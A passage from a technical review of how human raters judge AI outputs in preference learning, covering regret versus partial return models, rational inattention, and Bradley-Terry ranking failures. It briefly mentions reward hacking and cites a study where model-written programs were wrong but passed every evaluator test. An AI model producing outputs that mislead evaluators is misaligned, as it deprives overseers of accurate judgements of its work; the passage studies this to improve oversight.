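A more common problem arises in tasks that can take a varying number of steps. In the grid where every step has a reward of −1, adding 2 to each step's reward makes every step earn 1, so the best policy is to wander forever and never reach the goal. If raters compare segments by total reward, the labels stay the same, because two three-step segments both gain 6. Under the regret model the labels would change, because V* and the best actions change. Many developers avoid the problem by making every episode the same length or by normalising the learned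 rewards. Knox and colleagues point out that these fixes choose the missing constant without any evidence from raters. They propose instead to include segments in which the task ends early, and to fix the reward after the end at zero.

Under the partial return model, labels also contain no information about the discount factor when each segment is a single step. Many tasks have a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. It can change which policy is best, but it doesn't affect the partial return of one step. Chatbots are usually trained on single-step segments, because a whole answer counts as one step.

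These results concern how much a learner could infer from the labels if raters behaved as each model assumes. To test the models with limited data, Knox and colleagues generated 100 small grid worlds and again fitted each model to labels it had generated. With 30 labels, the regret model led to near-optimal behaviour in 83 of the worlds and the partial return model in 73. With 3,000 labels, the counts were 96 and 91. When they fitted each model to the other's labels, the partial return model did better than the regret model, so a developer who is unsure how raters judge takes a larger risk with the regret model.

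### The delivery experiment

Knox and colleagues tested whether people judge by regret, using a task in which a delivery van moves on a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination pays 50 dollars and hitting a sheep costs 50, and either event ends the trip. Ordinary road costs 1 per square and brick road costs 2. Some squares hold a coin worth 1 or a roadblock that costs 1. Subjects recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, learned these rules and drove the van in practice rounds. They then judged 40 to 50 pairs of three-move segments, and could also answer "same" or "can't tell". Because the experimenters had set the rewards, they could compare what each model learned with the true values.

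Of the 143 participants, the experimenters removed 58 who scored poorly on a test of the rules and another 35 who at least once preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one, which they took as a sign of misunderstanding or inattention. This left 50 subjects and 1,812 labels. Both models assign almost no probability to a preference for hitting a sheep, so removing those 35 probably did not bias the result towards the regret model. But the two exclusions together discarded nearly two-thirds of the subjects, including those most likely to have hurried or clicked carelessly, so the experiment tests what attentive people compare.

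Knox and colleagues gave each model the true rewards, fitted a single scaling factor, and measured the average cross-entropy loss on held-out labels. They also tried a more flexible model with separate weights for the value of the start state, the partial return and the value of the end state.

| Rater model | Loss on held-out labels (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Guessing, with probability 0.5 for every choice | 0.69 |
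| Partial return | 0.62 |
| Regret | 0.57 |
| Start value, partial return and end value, freely weighted | 0.55 |

None of the losses is close to zero, partly because a "same" answer adds at least 0.69 whatever the model predicts. The gap between regret and partial return would probably be smaller for pairs picked at random, since the experimenters chose many pairs because the two models disagree on them. The direction of the result is better supported, because among pairs with the same difference in partial return, subjects still tended to choose the segment in which the van's prospects had improved more, with a rank correlation of about 0.3.

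The weights in the flexible model show where people departed from regret. Regret gives equal weight to all three parts, with a minus sign for the start value. With the weight on partial return scaled to 1, the fitted weights were 0.94 for the end value and −0.53 for the start value. Subjects apparently gave nearly full weight to where the van ended up but only about half to where it started. They would therefore give an agent some undeserved credit for starting in a good position.

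Knox and colleagues also added a constant rate of random answers to each model, as Christiano and colleagues had done with their 10% allowance. They were surprised that this did not improve any of the losses, but the reason may be that the careless subjects had been removed.

To compare the policies learned from these labels, they divided the data into smaller training sets. With about 180 or more labels, both models always led to near-optimal driving, though the regret model's average return was almost always slightly higher. With between 18 and 90 labels, the regret model reached near-optimal driving more often. The flexible model predicted labels best, but it never reached near-optimal driving more often than the regret model.

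The partial return model did this well only after the experimenters collected more labels solely to improve its performance. The initial set of 1,437 labels contained no segments in which the trip ended early, so it could not determine the constant in the reward. On a scale where random driving scores 0 and optimal driving scores 1, the policy learned with partial return scored −12.7, compared with 0.999 for regret.

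The experiment has two limits that matter for the wider claim. The van always goes where the driver steers it, so the results cannot show whether raters forgive bad luck, which is the most distinctive prediction of the version of regret for tasks with random outcomes. The task is also small, with only six adjustable weights in its reward function. To compute regret, a learner has to know the best possible behaviour under every reward function it considers, which Knox and colleagues approximated with a set of policies they had worked out in advance.

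### Mistaking advantage for reward

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation for why systems trained on the partial return assumption work even if people judge by regret. Standard training fits a function that gives each step a number, so that the difference between two segments' sums predicts the labels. That function is the reward if raters judge by partial return, but the optimal advantage A* if they judge by regret. The developer runs the same code in both cases, but in the second case uses A* as if it were a reward.

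With unlimited data and a perfect fit, the mistake doesn't change the optimal policies, whatever the discount factor. In every state, the best action has an advantage A* of 0 and all others have negative advantages. An agent that collects advantages as rewards can therefore get at most 0 in total, which it does by always taking the best action. A* is also easier to learn from, because a bad action lowers the reward immediately instead of many steps later. In simulations, a standard learning algorithm needed less experience with A* than with the true reward. Reinforcement learning is still unnecessary here, since the agent could take the action with the highest A* in each state.

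Problems arise when the fit is imperfect. Adding a constant to every step leaves the labels unchanged, so they don't force the best action in each state to have a value of exactly 0. In the earlier grid, where every step has a reward of −1, stepping towards the goal has an advantage of 0 and stepping back has an advantage of −2, so each round trip loses 2. If the fitted function is too high by more than 1 per step, each round trip gives a positive reward, and the agent can collect it forever without reaching the goal. If the fitted function is too low, every loop loses reward and the agent will try to end the task, even in tasks where it should keep going.

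Using the fitted function as a reward often does little damage. In 1,080 simulated runs, it performed the same as acting on the function directly in all but 75. In 73 of those 75, the sign of the best loop's return correctly predicted which method did better. All the labels came from simulated raters who judged by regret. Including segments that continue after the task ends, with zero reward, brought the best action's value closer to 0 in most states but did not remove the error. Knox and colleagues therefore warn against relying on partial return just because it usually works.

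They apply the same reasoning to chatbots. Developers usually train a chatbot to give the highest-scoring answer to the current message and ignore the effect on later turns, which is equivalent to using a discount factor of 0. If the score is a reward, this is hard to justify, because a clarifying question may be worth little now but a great deal two messages later. If the score is an optimal advantage, it already includes the later effects, so choosing the highest-scoring answer is correct. This interpretation gives a more coherent account of standard practice and requires no change to the code, but it is not evidence that raters judge this way. Raters would have to foresee how the conversation could go after each answer, and those who don't read the answers to the end may not look that far ahead.

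### Variants that ask less of the rater, or more

Later work has mostly built on the regret model instead of repeating the human experiment. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) has its simulated raters compare whole episodes because partial return does not match human judgements of segments. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tries to make raters follow a chosen model instead of fitting the model to the raters.

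*Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) removes the need to compute optimal behaviour for every candidate reward. In reinforcement learning that also rewards some randomness in behaviour, the optimal advantage of an action equals a constant times the logarithm of the probability that the optimal policy takes it. The paper substitutes this into the regret formula and fits a policy directly to the labels. On simulated robot-arm tasks with camera images, the method matched earlier approaches based on reinforcement learning while running 1.6 times as fast with a quarter of the parameters. With more comparisons per segment, it outperformed them on five of six tasks. The method does not produce a reward model, so these results do not show that regret makes reward models more accurate.

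The formula also assumes that the agent will act optimally after the segment ends. Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, argue that regret should instead depend on the policy that produced the segment, so they replace Q* with the return that policy would achieve. In their example, a poor policy gets more from one state and an optimal policy gets more from another. If the data don't show which policy produced each segment, the preferences look contradictory, and the learner wrongly attributes this to randomness in the environment. They therefore record the policy along with each segment.

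Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, object that raters may not know what optimal behaviour looks like. In their model, a rater adds the reward so far to a rough estimate of the reward the agent will get if it continues in the same way. A rater who doesn't know the best route can therefore still prefer a robot that is approaching its target. The table shows how much raters are assumed to know in each model.

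| Rater model | What raters compare | What raters must be able to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Reward earned in the segment | The reward for each step shown |
| Regret, in Knox and colleagues | Shortfall from optimal choices | The best possible future from each state |
| Regret, in Cho and colleagues | Shortfall of the agent's own policy from the optimal one | The best possible future, and the future this agent would reach |
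| Reward plus expected future, in Assmus and colleagues | Reward so far plus what this agent would go on to earn | The future this agent would reach |

Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, extend the idea to chains of written reasoning. They argue that people judge an unfinished solution by imagining how it will continue and what the writer could have done instead. A rater who expects a half-finished proof to succeed may therefore judge it more favourably than one who expects it to fail. Their training method improved results on mathematical reasoning and human preference benchmarks. These gains, like those Assmus and colleagues report in robot control and language-model training, are only indirect evidence about how raters think, because a method can train a model well for reasons unrelated to its account of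 the rater.

### Raters with wrong beliefs about the task

All the models that look ahead assume that raters know what each action will lead to. Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026), in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, presented at the AI conference IJCAI, tested what happens when raters do not. In their randomised experiment, 211 participants helped plan a route for an elf who wanted a cookie and had to avoid holes in the ground. Half read that the ground was stable and that walking along an edge was safe, and the other half that the ground was slippery and the elf might fall. The goal was the same for everyone, and nobody saw the elf walk, so participants could not correct their beliefs.

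Participants gave feedback by choosing between two routes, dragging a route into a new shape, and placing obstacles to make the elf replan. Shaheen and colleagues measured how close the resulting routes were to the best routes for stable and slippery ground. The instructions shifted this measure by about one standard deviation in total. Changed beliefs about slipping accounted for 0.59 of a standard deviation on maps that showed grass and 0.33 on maps that showed ice. They detected no difference in the effect between the three kinds of feedback.

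The measured beliefs did not account for the rest of the shift. Some participants may have taken the instructions as a hint about which routes the experimenters wanted, although the text only described the ground. How much of the shift came through beliefs is also less certain than the total shift, because the experimenters assigned the instructions at random but could only measure the beliefs. Most participants were university students, and real misconceptions are usually subtler than a notice that the ground is slippery.

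A learner that assumes raters know the truth will treat a rater's false belief as a preference. In the model that Shaheen and colleagues used to compute routes, falling into a hole carries a penalty of 100, and the chance of slipping from a square beside a hole is one in three. A rater who wrongly believes the ground is slippery will treat each such square as if it carried a penalty of about 33. If the ground is stable, the learner can fit the labels only by adding a penalty of that size to the reward, and the agent will then avoid safe shortcuts. More time per comparison would not help, because the rater would still not know that the ground is stable. Raters can also have false beliefs about what the agent can do.

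### Regret as an account of limited effort

The regret model keeps the rest of Bradley-Terry, so it still doesn't account for how hard a difference is to see. Suppose one van visibly doubles back, and another turns onto a street that proves more expensive ten squares later. The two mistakes can have the same regret, in which case the model predicts that raters will miss them equally often.

Judging by regret also takes more work than judging by partial return. In the delivery task, a rater who uses partial return adds up three numbers for each segment, while one who computes regret exactly must also find the best route to the destination from the start and end of each segment. If raters chose the method that takes the least effort, partial return should have fitted their labels better than regret.

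People may instead use a simpler substitute for optimal value, such as whether the van is getting closer to its destination. That would usually give the same answer as regret, and it would be a sensible use of limited effort. It might also explain why subjects gave too little weight to the start state, if they looked mainly at where the van ended up. The two accounts differ when the best route begins by moving away from the destination. An experiment could show raters pairs in which one van moves closer and the other starts on the better route, and vary the time limit. If hurried raters favoured the first van and unhurried raters the second, regret would describe careful judgement and the substitute would describe judgement under time pressure.

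Regret matters for measuring effort, even without a theory of effort, because a learner that is wrong about what raters compare will treat good judgement as error. In the example with regrets of 0 and 4, raters choose the better segment 98% of the time, although its partial return is no higher. A developer who equates reward with partial return in the log-odds equation would find a reward gap of 0 and a default term of 4. If the developer then removed the default term as a bias, all of the raters' correct judgement would be lost. Across many comparisons, the same mistake can make careful raters look random and make the estimate of β too low.

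A model of effort can use regret as its starting point by letting β vary between comparisons and allowing a default term:

log odds of A over B = β × (regret of B − regret of A) + η.

For the most common chatbot comparisons, however, switching to regret makes no difference. Knox and colleagues show that the regret and partial return models are equivalent when both segments start in the same state, nothing is random, and both run to the end of the task. Two complete answers to the same question meet these conditions if no further conversation follows. The optimal value at the start cancels out and no reward remains to be earned at the end, so only the difference in reward is left. If a rater chooses the longer answer because checking the shorter one would take ten minutes, both models explain the choice in the same wrong way.

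## Rational inattention: a rater who spends effort only where it pays

The log-odds equation can describe a rater who skims or favours long answers, but it doesn't explain why the sensitivity β is high for one comparison and low for another, or where the default term η comes from. Rational inattention, a theory that the economist Christopher Sims introduced in 1998, derives both from the single assumption that attention takes effort and people make that effort only where they expect a better choice to be worth it.

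### Resource-rational analysis

Rational inattention is a special case of a method that Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, set out for psychology. The researcher first states the problem that a person is trying to solve, then lists the mental operations available and what each one costs in time and effort. The next step is to find the strategy with the highest value of

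expected value of the result − expected cost of reaching it.

The researcher then compares this strategy with what people do. If the two differ, they revise the assumptions about the problem or the effort involved and try again. They stop when the assumptions are realistic enough, even if some mismatch remains.

Lieder and Griffiths give the example of someone who wants to win at least $5 and can choose one of seven gambles. The second gamble pays between $5.50 and $9.75, so the person takes it without looking at the remaining five. This is a mistake under a theory that ignores the effort of thinking, but it may be the best strategy if reading each gamble takes effort.

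Lieder and Griffiths suggest that evolution and learning have already supplied good shortcuts for most decisions, so people do not have to work out the best strategy in their heads. They write that it is "too early to know" how resource-rational people are, and present the approach as a way to turn assumptions about mental limits into testable models.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues prefer resource rationality to a list of known biases as a starting assumption for AI systems that learn from human choices, partly because it suggests new biases that experiments can look for. Under this assumption, a learner can expect people to favour short computations and simple mental pictures of a problem. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite systems of this kind that infer a person's goal from a failed plan or mistaken reasoning. A learner that expected competence could wrongly conclude that the person intended the failure.

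### Putting a price on attention

To apply the method to raters, we need a measure of effort. *Resource-rational decision making* (Bhui, Lai and Gershman, 2021) reviews models that treat the mind as a communication channel with limited capacity, which takes in evidence and produces a choice. Effort is measured by how closely the choice depends on the evidence.

The usual measure of this dependence is mutual information, which here is the average amount by which knowing the rater's label reduces uncertainty about the evidence on the answers. If the rater clicks at random, or always picks the answer on the left, knowing the label doesn't reduce that uncertainty, so the mutual information is zero. If each answer is equally likely to be the better one and the rater always finds out which, the mutual information is one bit, or 0.69 in the natural logarithms used here.

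Matějka and McKay (2015), in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, gave an intuitive reason to model the effort of attention in this way. Suppose someone learns by asking yes-or-no questions, each of which takes the same effort. If they choose their questions well, the total effort is proportional to the mutual information. They can ask about anything, so they can learn a lot about one feature and nothing about another. They also never spend effort on information that would not affect their choice. Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021), in *Rational Inattention*, point out that someone with two options therefore tries to learn which is better, but not by how much.

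The rater's problem is to maximise

expected payoff − κ × mutual information between evidence and label,

where κ (kappa) is the price of a unit of information. Suppose that a correct label is worth 1 to the rater and a wrong one 0, that either answer is equally likely to be better, and that κ is 0.5.

| Chance of a correct label | Mutual information | Cost of attention | Payoff minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
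| 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.68 |
| 0.88 | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.72 |
| 0.95 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.35 | 0.65 |

This rater does best by being right 88% of the time. They could avoid the remaining errors, but the added accuracy wouldn't be worth the extra effort.

### Deriving the rater's choice

To find the general solution, suppose the rater becomes slightly more likely to choose A when given one particular body of evidence. The expected payoff rises in proportion to u(A), the payoff from choosing A given that evidence. The attention penalty rises in proportion to κ × log[P(A | evidence) / P(A)], where P(A | evidence) is the chance of choosing A given this evidence and P(A) is that chance averaged over all the evidence the rater might have met. The rater needs more information to make a choice that departs further from their average behaviour.

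Any probability that A gains, B loses. At the best strategy, a small shift in either direction must therefore bring no net gain:

u(A) − κ log[P(A | evidence) / P(A)] = u(B) − κ log[P(B | evidence) / P(B)].

Rearranging gives the log odds of the rater's choice:

log odds of A over B = log[P(A) / P(B)] + (1/κ) × (u(A) − u(B)).

This is Matějka and McKay's result for two options. The sensitivity β is 1/κ, so the rater is more sensitive to the payoff gap when information takes less effort to acquire. The default term η is log[P(A) / P(B)], which reflects what the rater expected before studying the answers. In the example above, η is 0 and β is 2, which gives the 88% in the table.

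If the two answers look alike before the rater studies them, η is zero and the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry. Sun and colleagues had to assume that raters' errors follow a logistic distribution, whereas here the logistic curve results from the way the model penalizes attention.

Doubling both payoffs has the same effect on the rater's choices as halving κ, because the formula depends only on the ratio of payoffs to κ.

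### First impressions

A rater can usually see which answer is longer before reading either. Suppose the longer answer is better in 70% of pairs and the rater knows this from experience. We then have to solve for the rater's average rate of choosing the longer answer, because it must match the choices that the formula produces across all pairs. With κ at 0.5, that rate is 76%, and η is 1.17 in favour of the longer answer. The table shows what happens if information takes twice as much effort to obtain (κ = 1).

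| Price κ | Sensitivity β | Default η towards the longer answer | Picks the longer answer when it is better | Picks the longer answer when it is worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.17 | 96% | 30% |
| 1 | 1 | 2.63 | 97% | 84% |

A rater who finds reading more tiring becomes less sensitive to quality (lower β) and relies more on length (higher η). In this model, random error and bias can therefore have the same cause, even though they need different remedies. The experiment by Broukhim and colleagues weakly supports this, since length had a slightly smaller effect on raters who had to listen to each answer to the end.

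Bhui and colleagues describe a similar effect over time. When taking in information requires a lot of effort, people lean towards whatever they have chosen most often, which can look like stubborn repetition. This might help explain why students in Abdulmumin and colleagues' tweet-labelling study produced longer runs of identical labels as the weeks went by, although careless clicking would produce the same pattern.

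If the first impression is reliable enough, the rater stops reading altogether. This happens once the longer answer is better in more than 88% of pairs when κ is 0.5, and in more than 73% when κ is 1. Maćkowiak and colleagues describe a similar case in which an employer pays less attention to individual job applicants as the employer's prior belief about their group becomes more one-sided. Beyond some point, the employer accepts or rejects members of the group without looking at their applications.

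Rare flaws are therefore easy to miss. Suppose one answer looks better at a glance but has a 5% chance of containing a serious hidden error that makes it the worse choice. With κ at 0.5 and equal payoffs for every correct label, the rater never checks. Checking is worthwhile only if the penalty for missing the error is at least 1.4 times the penalty for an ordinary mistake. This strategy is best for the rater, but a developer who cares about rare errors would want a different one.

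### Hard because close, hard because hidden

Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, applies the theory to reward models. Xing uses a simplified version, called a reduced form, in which the payoff gap is the gap in deliberative reward:

log odds of A over B = η + β × (deliberative reward of A − deliberative reward of B).

Both η and β can vary between comparisons. The sensitivity β, which Xing calls the attention multiplier, cannot be negative. When it is zero, the label carries no information about the reward gap. The default η includes the rater's prior expectation and the effects of order, format and anything else that stands out.

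In this model, raters can split almost evenly for two reasons. The comparison may be close, meaning that the two answers have nearly the same deliberative reward, or the difference may be hidden, meaning that one answer is much better but it takes a lot of effort to see why.

Suppose two summaries are equally accurate and one contains a clumsy sentence. The reward gap is 0.2, and the flaw is easy to see, so β is 1. In another comparison, two answers give medical advice, and one includes a dangerous dose in an otherwise sensible paragraph. The gap is 2, but raters would have to look up the drug to notice, so β is 0.1. With no default, the log odds are 0.2 in both cases, and raters choose the better answer 55% of the time. A Bradley-Terry fit that sets β to 1 gives a gap of 0.2 for both.

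The choice rates in the two comparisons would diverge if raters paid more attention. With enough time and help to bring β to 1 in both, raters would still choose the better summary 55% of the time but would choose the safer medical answer 88% of the time.

Xing argues that the hidden kind matters most for AI alignment, because a capable system's worst outputs may be fluent and helpful on the surface. For example, the programs in the study by Wen and colleagues were wrong but passed every test the evaluators thought to run.

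Limited attention does little harm if it is the same everywhere. With β constant and η zero, a Bradley-Terry fit only rescales the deliberative rewards, although developers need more labels to estimate the smaller gaps. Uneven attention causes the damage. In the example, it makes one gap look the same as another a tenth its size, and across several comparisons it can reverse the order of two answers in the fitted model.

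### Evidence from people counting balls

Experiments can test the theory's predictions when the right answer is known. In *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, Dean and Neligh (2018) showed students a screen with 100 red and blue balls and asked them to choose between options whose rewards depended on how many were red. There was no time limit, so anyone willing to count could get every answer right. In two of the four experiments, students earned points that raised their chance of winning a cash prize, and in the other two they earned cash.

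The first experiment tested whether people adjust their attention at all. The screen showed either 49 or 51 red balls. In one version, students could take a safe 50 points or choose an option that gave 40 points if there were 49 red balls and 55 if there were 51. With so little to gain, counting was hardly worthwhile. Dean and Neligh then added a third option, which gave 100 points for 49 red balls and nothing for 51. This made counting worthwhile, and students who found 51 red balls now had a reason to choose the 55-point option.

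Adding the third option made students more likely to choose that alternative. A model in which people perceive each option with a fixed amount of noise cannot produce this result, because in such a model a new option can only take choices away from the old ones. Sun and colleagues' account of Bradley-Terry is a model of this type, with fixed values and random perception errors. Raters who compare two answers never face a third option, but the experiment is good evidence that people examine options more carefully when they gain more from doing so.

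Another experiment varied the reward for a correct answer from 5 to 95 points. Accuracy rose with the reward, but less than the theory predicts if the cost of attention is proportional to mutual information. The log odds of a correct answer should then be proportional to the reward, so a student who is right 60% of the time for 5 points should be right 96% of the time for 40 points. Most students responded more weakly, and the cost of attention seemed to vary widely among them.

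Dean and Neligh also varied the prior probability of each number of red balls. Students largely made good use of these probabilities, which supports the idea that the default term depends on prior expectations.

The last experiment is the most relevant to hidden differences. Students judged whether a screen showed more than 50 red balls, and a correct answer earned them $10 whatever the exact number. They made more mistakes when the number was close to 50. The theory predicts equal accuracy for 51 balls and for 60, because mutual information does not depend on how similar two screens look.

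This is a problem for the simplest version of the theory, which assumes that a unit of information always takes the same effort to acquire. β would then be the same in every comparison, and no difference would be more hidden than another. Xing's model can represent hidden differences only because it lets the effort per unit vary by comparison. The experiment justifies that choice, but the theory does not predict which comparisons will have a high effort per unit.

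### Is mutual information the right cost?

The logistic formula follows from a particular measure of effort, not from limited attention in general. Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues (2017), in *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention*, prove that a broad family of effort measures can reproduce any model in which people add random noise to the value of each option. One member of the family gives Thurstone's model, with its normal errors, instead of the logistic curve.

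Maćkowiak and colleagues defend mutual information as a convenient benchmark. They argue that many of the theory's broad predictions, such as more attention to more important questions, would still hold with a different measure of effort. They think mutual information works best when people can ask any question they like, and less well when they have to search for information with their eyes. Rating a long answer is closer to searching, because a rater has to read the text line by line and cannot just ask whether it contains an error.

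The exact shape of the curve probably matters little for reward modelling, since logistic and normal models usually give very similar fits. The failure to account for hard-to-see differences matters more, because it concerns how β varies between comparisons.

### Gaps between the theory and the reduced form

Xing describes the equation with η and β as motivated by the theory but not derived from it. The original formula gives the choice probability for one body of evidence, but a dataset often mixes many, and an average of logistic curves is not logistic. Suppose half the comparisons in a group have log odds of 4 and the other half 0. Raters choose the better option 74% of the time overall, which corresponds to log odds of 1.05, not the average of 2.

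The equation holds exactly in one case that Xing works out, where the evidence is fixed but the rater does not know it before looking. This case reasonably describes many raters judging the same pair of answers, if they have the same expectations and find attention equally effortful.

The simplification still loses one of the original theory's more testable predictions, that tired raters will become less sensitive and more biased together. In that theory, the rater's expectations and the effort required per unit of information together determine η, so an increase in that effort changes β and η in a predictable way. Xing removes this link by letting η vary freely so that it can include order and format effects.

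### What raters are paid for

In the theory, raters maximise their own payoff, and Xing assumes that this payoff follows the criterion the developer intended. Casper and colleagues' point about paying annotators per example suggests that it often won't. If a rater earns the same amount for every label and cares about nothing else, the payoff gap is zero and the best strategy is to give the task no attention.

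Most raters do better than that, presumably because they take some pride in the work or expect someone to check it. But occasional checks may provide only a weak incentive. The rater in the first table is right 88% of the time when every label counts towards pay. If only a random one in ten labels counts, and the rater has no other motive, the expected payoff from a correct label falls to a tenth. This has the same effect as making information take ten times as much effort to acquire, and accuracy drops to 55%.

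A developer who rewards agreement with other raters creates a different problem, because a rater's best strategy is then to predict what the others will choose. If the others favour long answers, the rater will choose long answers too, even after reading carefully.

The formula still applies if the rater's own payoff gap replaces the gap in deliberative reward, but developers then learn from the labels what the rater was paid for. Developers have grounds for treating the two gaps as the same only where they can check labels against a trusted answer and pay for accuracy, so the model is most useful there.

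Raters may also fail to choose the best strategy even when the incentives are right. Bronchetti, Magenheim and colleagues ran experiments in which people could get help that reduced the effort of attention. Demand for this help rose with the reward for accuracy, but by less than it would have if people had correctly understood how much effort attention took them. Practice and feedback did not necessarily fix the problem.

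Maćkowiak and colleagues expect the theory to work best for repeated decisions, such as a manager screening hundreds of CVs a day. Annotation is also repetitive, and raters probably learn quickly which shortcuts save time. They have less chance to learn whether those shortcuts are accurate, since many never find out if a label was right.

### Can the theory fit anything?

Caplin and Dean worked out which patterns of choice could be explained by some cost of information, without assuming mutual information or any other specific cost. This makes the theory testable, whereas a theory that could explain any choice by assuming a suitable cost would be of little use. The first test is whether people make the best use of what they have learned, so that no consistent switch from one answer to another would raise their payoff. The second is whether they direct their attention sensibly, so that swapping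 the attention they gave to one problem with the attention they gave to another would not raise their total payoff. In the experiment with varying rewards, the second test requires that accuracy never fall as the reward rises. Dean and Neligh found no significant violation of either test in 81% of their subjects.

These tests need many choices by the same person, under different payoffs, with known right answers. Preference datasets usually have none of these, which makes the objection much harder to answer. Xing proves that if η can vary freely between comparisons, any set of rewards can fit any set of label probabilities. The 55% split in the medical example could also mean that the answer raters slightly prefer is worse by 2, with β at 0.1 and a default of 0.4 in its favour, since 0.4 − 0.1 × 2 is again 0.2.

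Setting every default to zero rules out this last explanation but doesn't determine the sizes of the gaps. Any rewards that rank the more popular answer higher in each pair will fit, as long as β can vary to match.

This limits what Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' proposal can achieve on its own. For comparisons, resource rationality can make rewards identifiable only if the developer knows something, from a source other than the labels, about how much attention different judgments take. If those amounts can take whatever values fit best, assuming that raters are rational rules out very little. Before seeing any labels, a developer could reasonably build in the assumption, for instance, that checking a claim against a 5,000-token passage takes more attention than spotting a spelling mistake.

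## What a Bradley-Terry reward model learns from unevenly attentive raters

Fitting a Bradley-Terry model to comparisons always yields rewards, even if the raters did not behave as the model assumes. If raters are equally sensitive in every comparison and have no default, the fitted rewards are the deliberative rewards on a different scale. If their sensitivity varies between comparisons, there may be no rewards that reproduce their choices. The fitted rewards are then a compromise, and Xing shows that they can rank options wrongly.

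### The cycle test

Suppose raters compare three answers to the same question, A, B and C. Under Bradley-Terry, the log odds of each choice equal the reward gap, so going round the loop from A to B to C and back gives

(r(A) − r(B)) + (r(B) − r(C)) + (r(C) − r(A)) = 0.

Around a loop of options, each reward appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the log odds sum to zero. Xing proves that the reverse also holds. If the log odds sum to zero around every loop, some set of rewards fits them exactly, and it is unique up to a constant added to every reward. If one option's reward is set to 0, each other option's reward is the sum of the log odds along any chain of comparisons from it to that option. All chains give the same sum because the log odds around every loop sum to zero.

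Uneven sensitivity usually breaks the rule. Suppose A, B and C have deliberative rewards of 2, 1 and 0. If β is 1 for every pair, the log odds are 1 for A over B, 1 for B over C and 2 for A over C, and the sum around the loop is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. If A and C are harder to compare and β drops to 0.5 for that pair alone, the sum is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so no rewards fit all three log odds.

Data can fail the test even when the majorities agree on a ranking. If 60% of raters choose A over B, 60% choose B over C and 60% choose A over C, the majorities rank A first, B second and C third, but the log odds around the loop from A to B to C and back to A sum to 0.41 instead of zero. Singh and Davidov (2026) point out in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* that majorities form a cycle only when the part of the log odds that rewards cannot fit outweighs the part that they can.

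Checking every group of three options is enough if raters have compared every pair. If some pairs are missing, a larger loop can fail even when every group of three passes, as in the six-option example in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (2008).

### A wrong ranking from correct majorities

Xing constructs a case where most raters choose the better option in every pair, but the fitted rewards rank the second-best option first. The deliberative rewards are again 2, 1 and 0, there is no default, and e is a small positive number.

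| Pair | True gap | Sensitivity β | Log odds | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | e | e | −2e/3 |
| A over C | 2 | e/2 | e | 8e/3 |
| B over C | 1 | 5e | 5e | 10e/3 |

This pattern could arise if B and C were nearly identical, except that C left out an important warning, and A was organised very differently. Raters would spot the missing warning at once when they compared B with C. They would have to read both answers closely when comparing A with B or C to see that A is better.

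The loop sums to e + 5e − e = 5e, so no rewards fit exactly. When choices are close to even, fitting Bradley-Terry is approximately the same as minimising the squared differences between the observed log odds and the fitted gaps. With C's reward set to 0 and all pairs equally common, the fit minimises

(r(A) − r(B) − e)² + (r(A) − e)² + (r(B) − 5e)².

Setting the derivatives to zero gives 2r(A) − r(B) = 2e and 2r(B) − r(A) = 4e, so r(A) = 8e/3 and r(B) = 10e/3. The fit spreads the error of 5e equally over the three pairs, 5e/3 each, which is enough to turn A's lead over B into a deficit.

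The reversal occurs even when e is as large as 0.4. Raters then choose A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% and B over C 88%. An exact Bradley-Terry fit gives A a reward of 0.98 and B a reward of 1.11, so a system trained to find the highest reward would produce B.

The Bradley-Terry model ranks B above A because B has the higher average win rate. A wins 60% of its comparisons, while B wins 40% against A and 88% against C, or 64% on average. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that a Bradley-Terry fit ranks options by average win rate when all pairs are equally likely to appear. The voting rule Borda count ranks candidates in the same way, and it can pass over a candidate who would beat every other candidate head to head.

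Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022) had found the same kind of failure in games in *On the Limitations of Elo*. If the first of three players beats each of the others slightly more than half the time, and the second nearly always beats the third, the fitted scores can rank the second player highest. Xing adds a reason to expect this pattern from human raters.

Under the least-squares approximation, the model ranks B above A when the log odds of B over C exceed those of A over C plus twice those of A over B. With rewards of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C, this requires raters to be more than four times as sensitive to the difference between B and C as to the other two differences. If A is only slightly better than B, with rewards of 1.1, 1 and 0, the factor has to exceed just 1.3. Moderately uneven attention can therefore reverse the order of two close options, but not when one is clearly better.

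The result also depends on which pairs the developer asks about. If raters compare A with B twice as often as each of the other pairs, the least-squares fit gives A and B equal rewards. If they compare A with B more often than that, A comes first. The raters' choice probabilities are the same in each case, so two developers with equally attentive raters and unlimited labels could still learn different rankings if they ask about the pairs in different proportions. Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024), in *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity*, prove a general version for the Elo system used in chess, where the ratings depend on who plays whom when the model's assumptions fail.

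### Looking for cycles in Chatbot Arena votes

Chatbot Arena is a public website where people see answers from two anonymous language models and vote for the better one. Xing used its votes to test whether real comparisons fail the cycle test by more than chance would explain. Xing dropped ties, which made up 31% of the votes, and then pairs of models with fewer than 100 remaining votes. This left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs drawn from 32 models.

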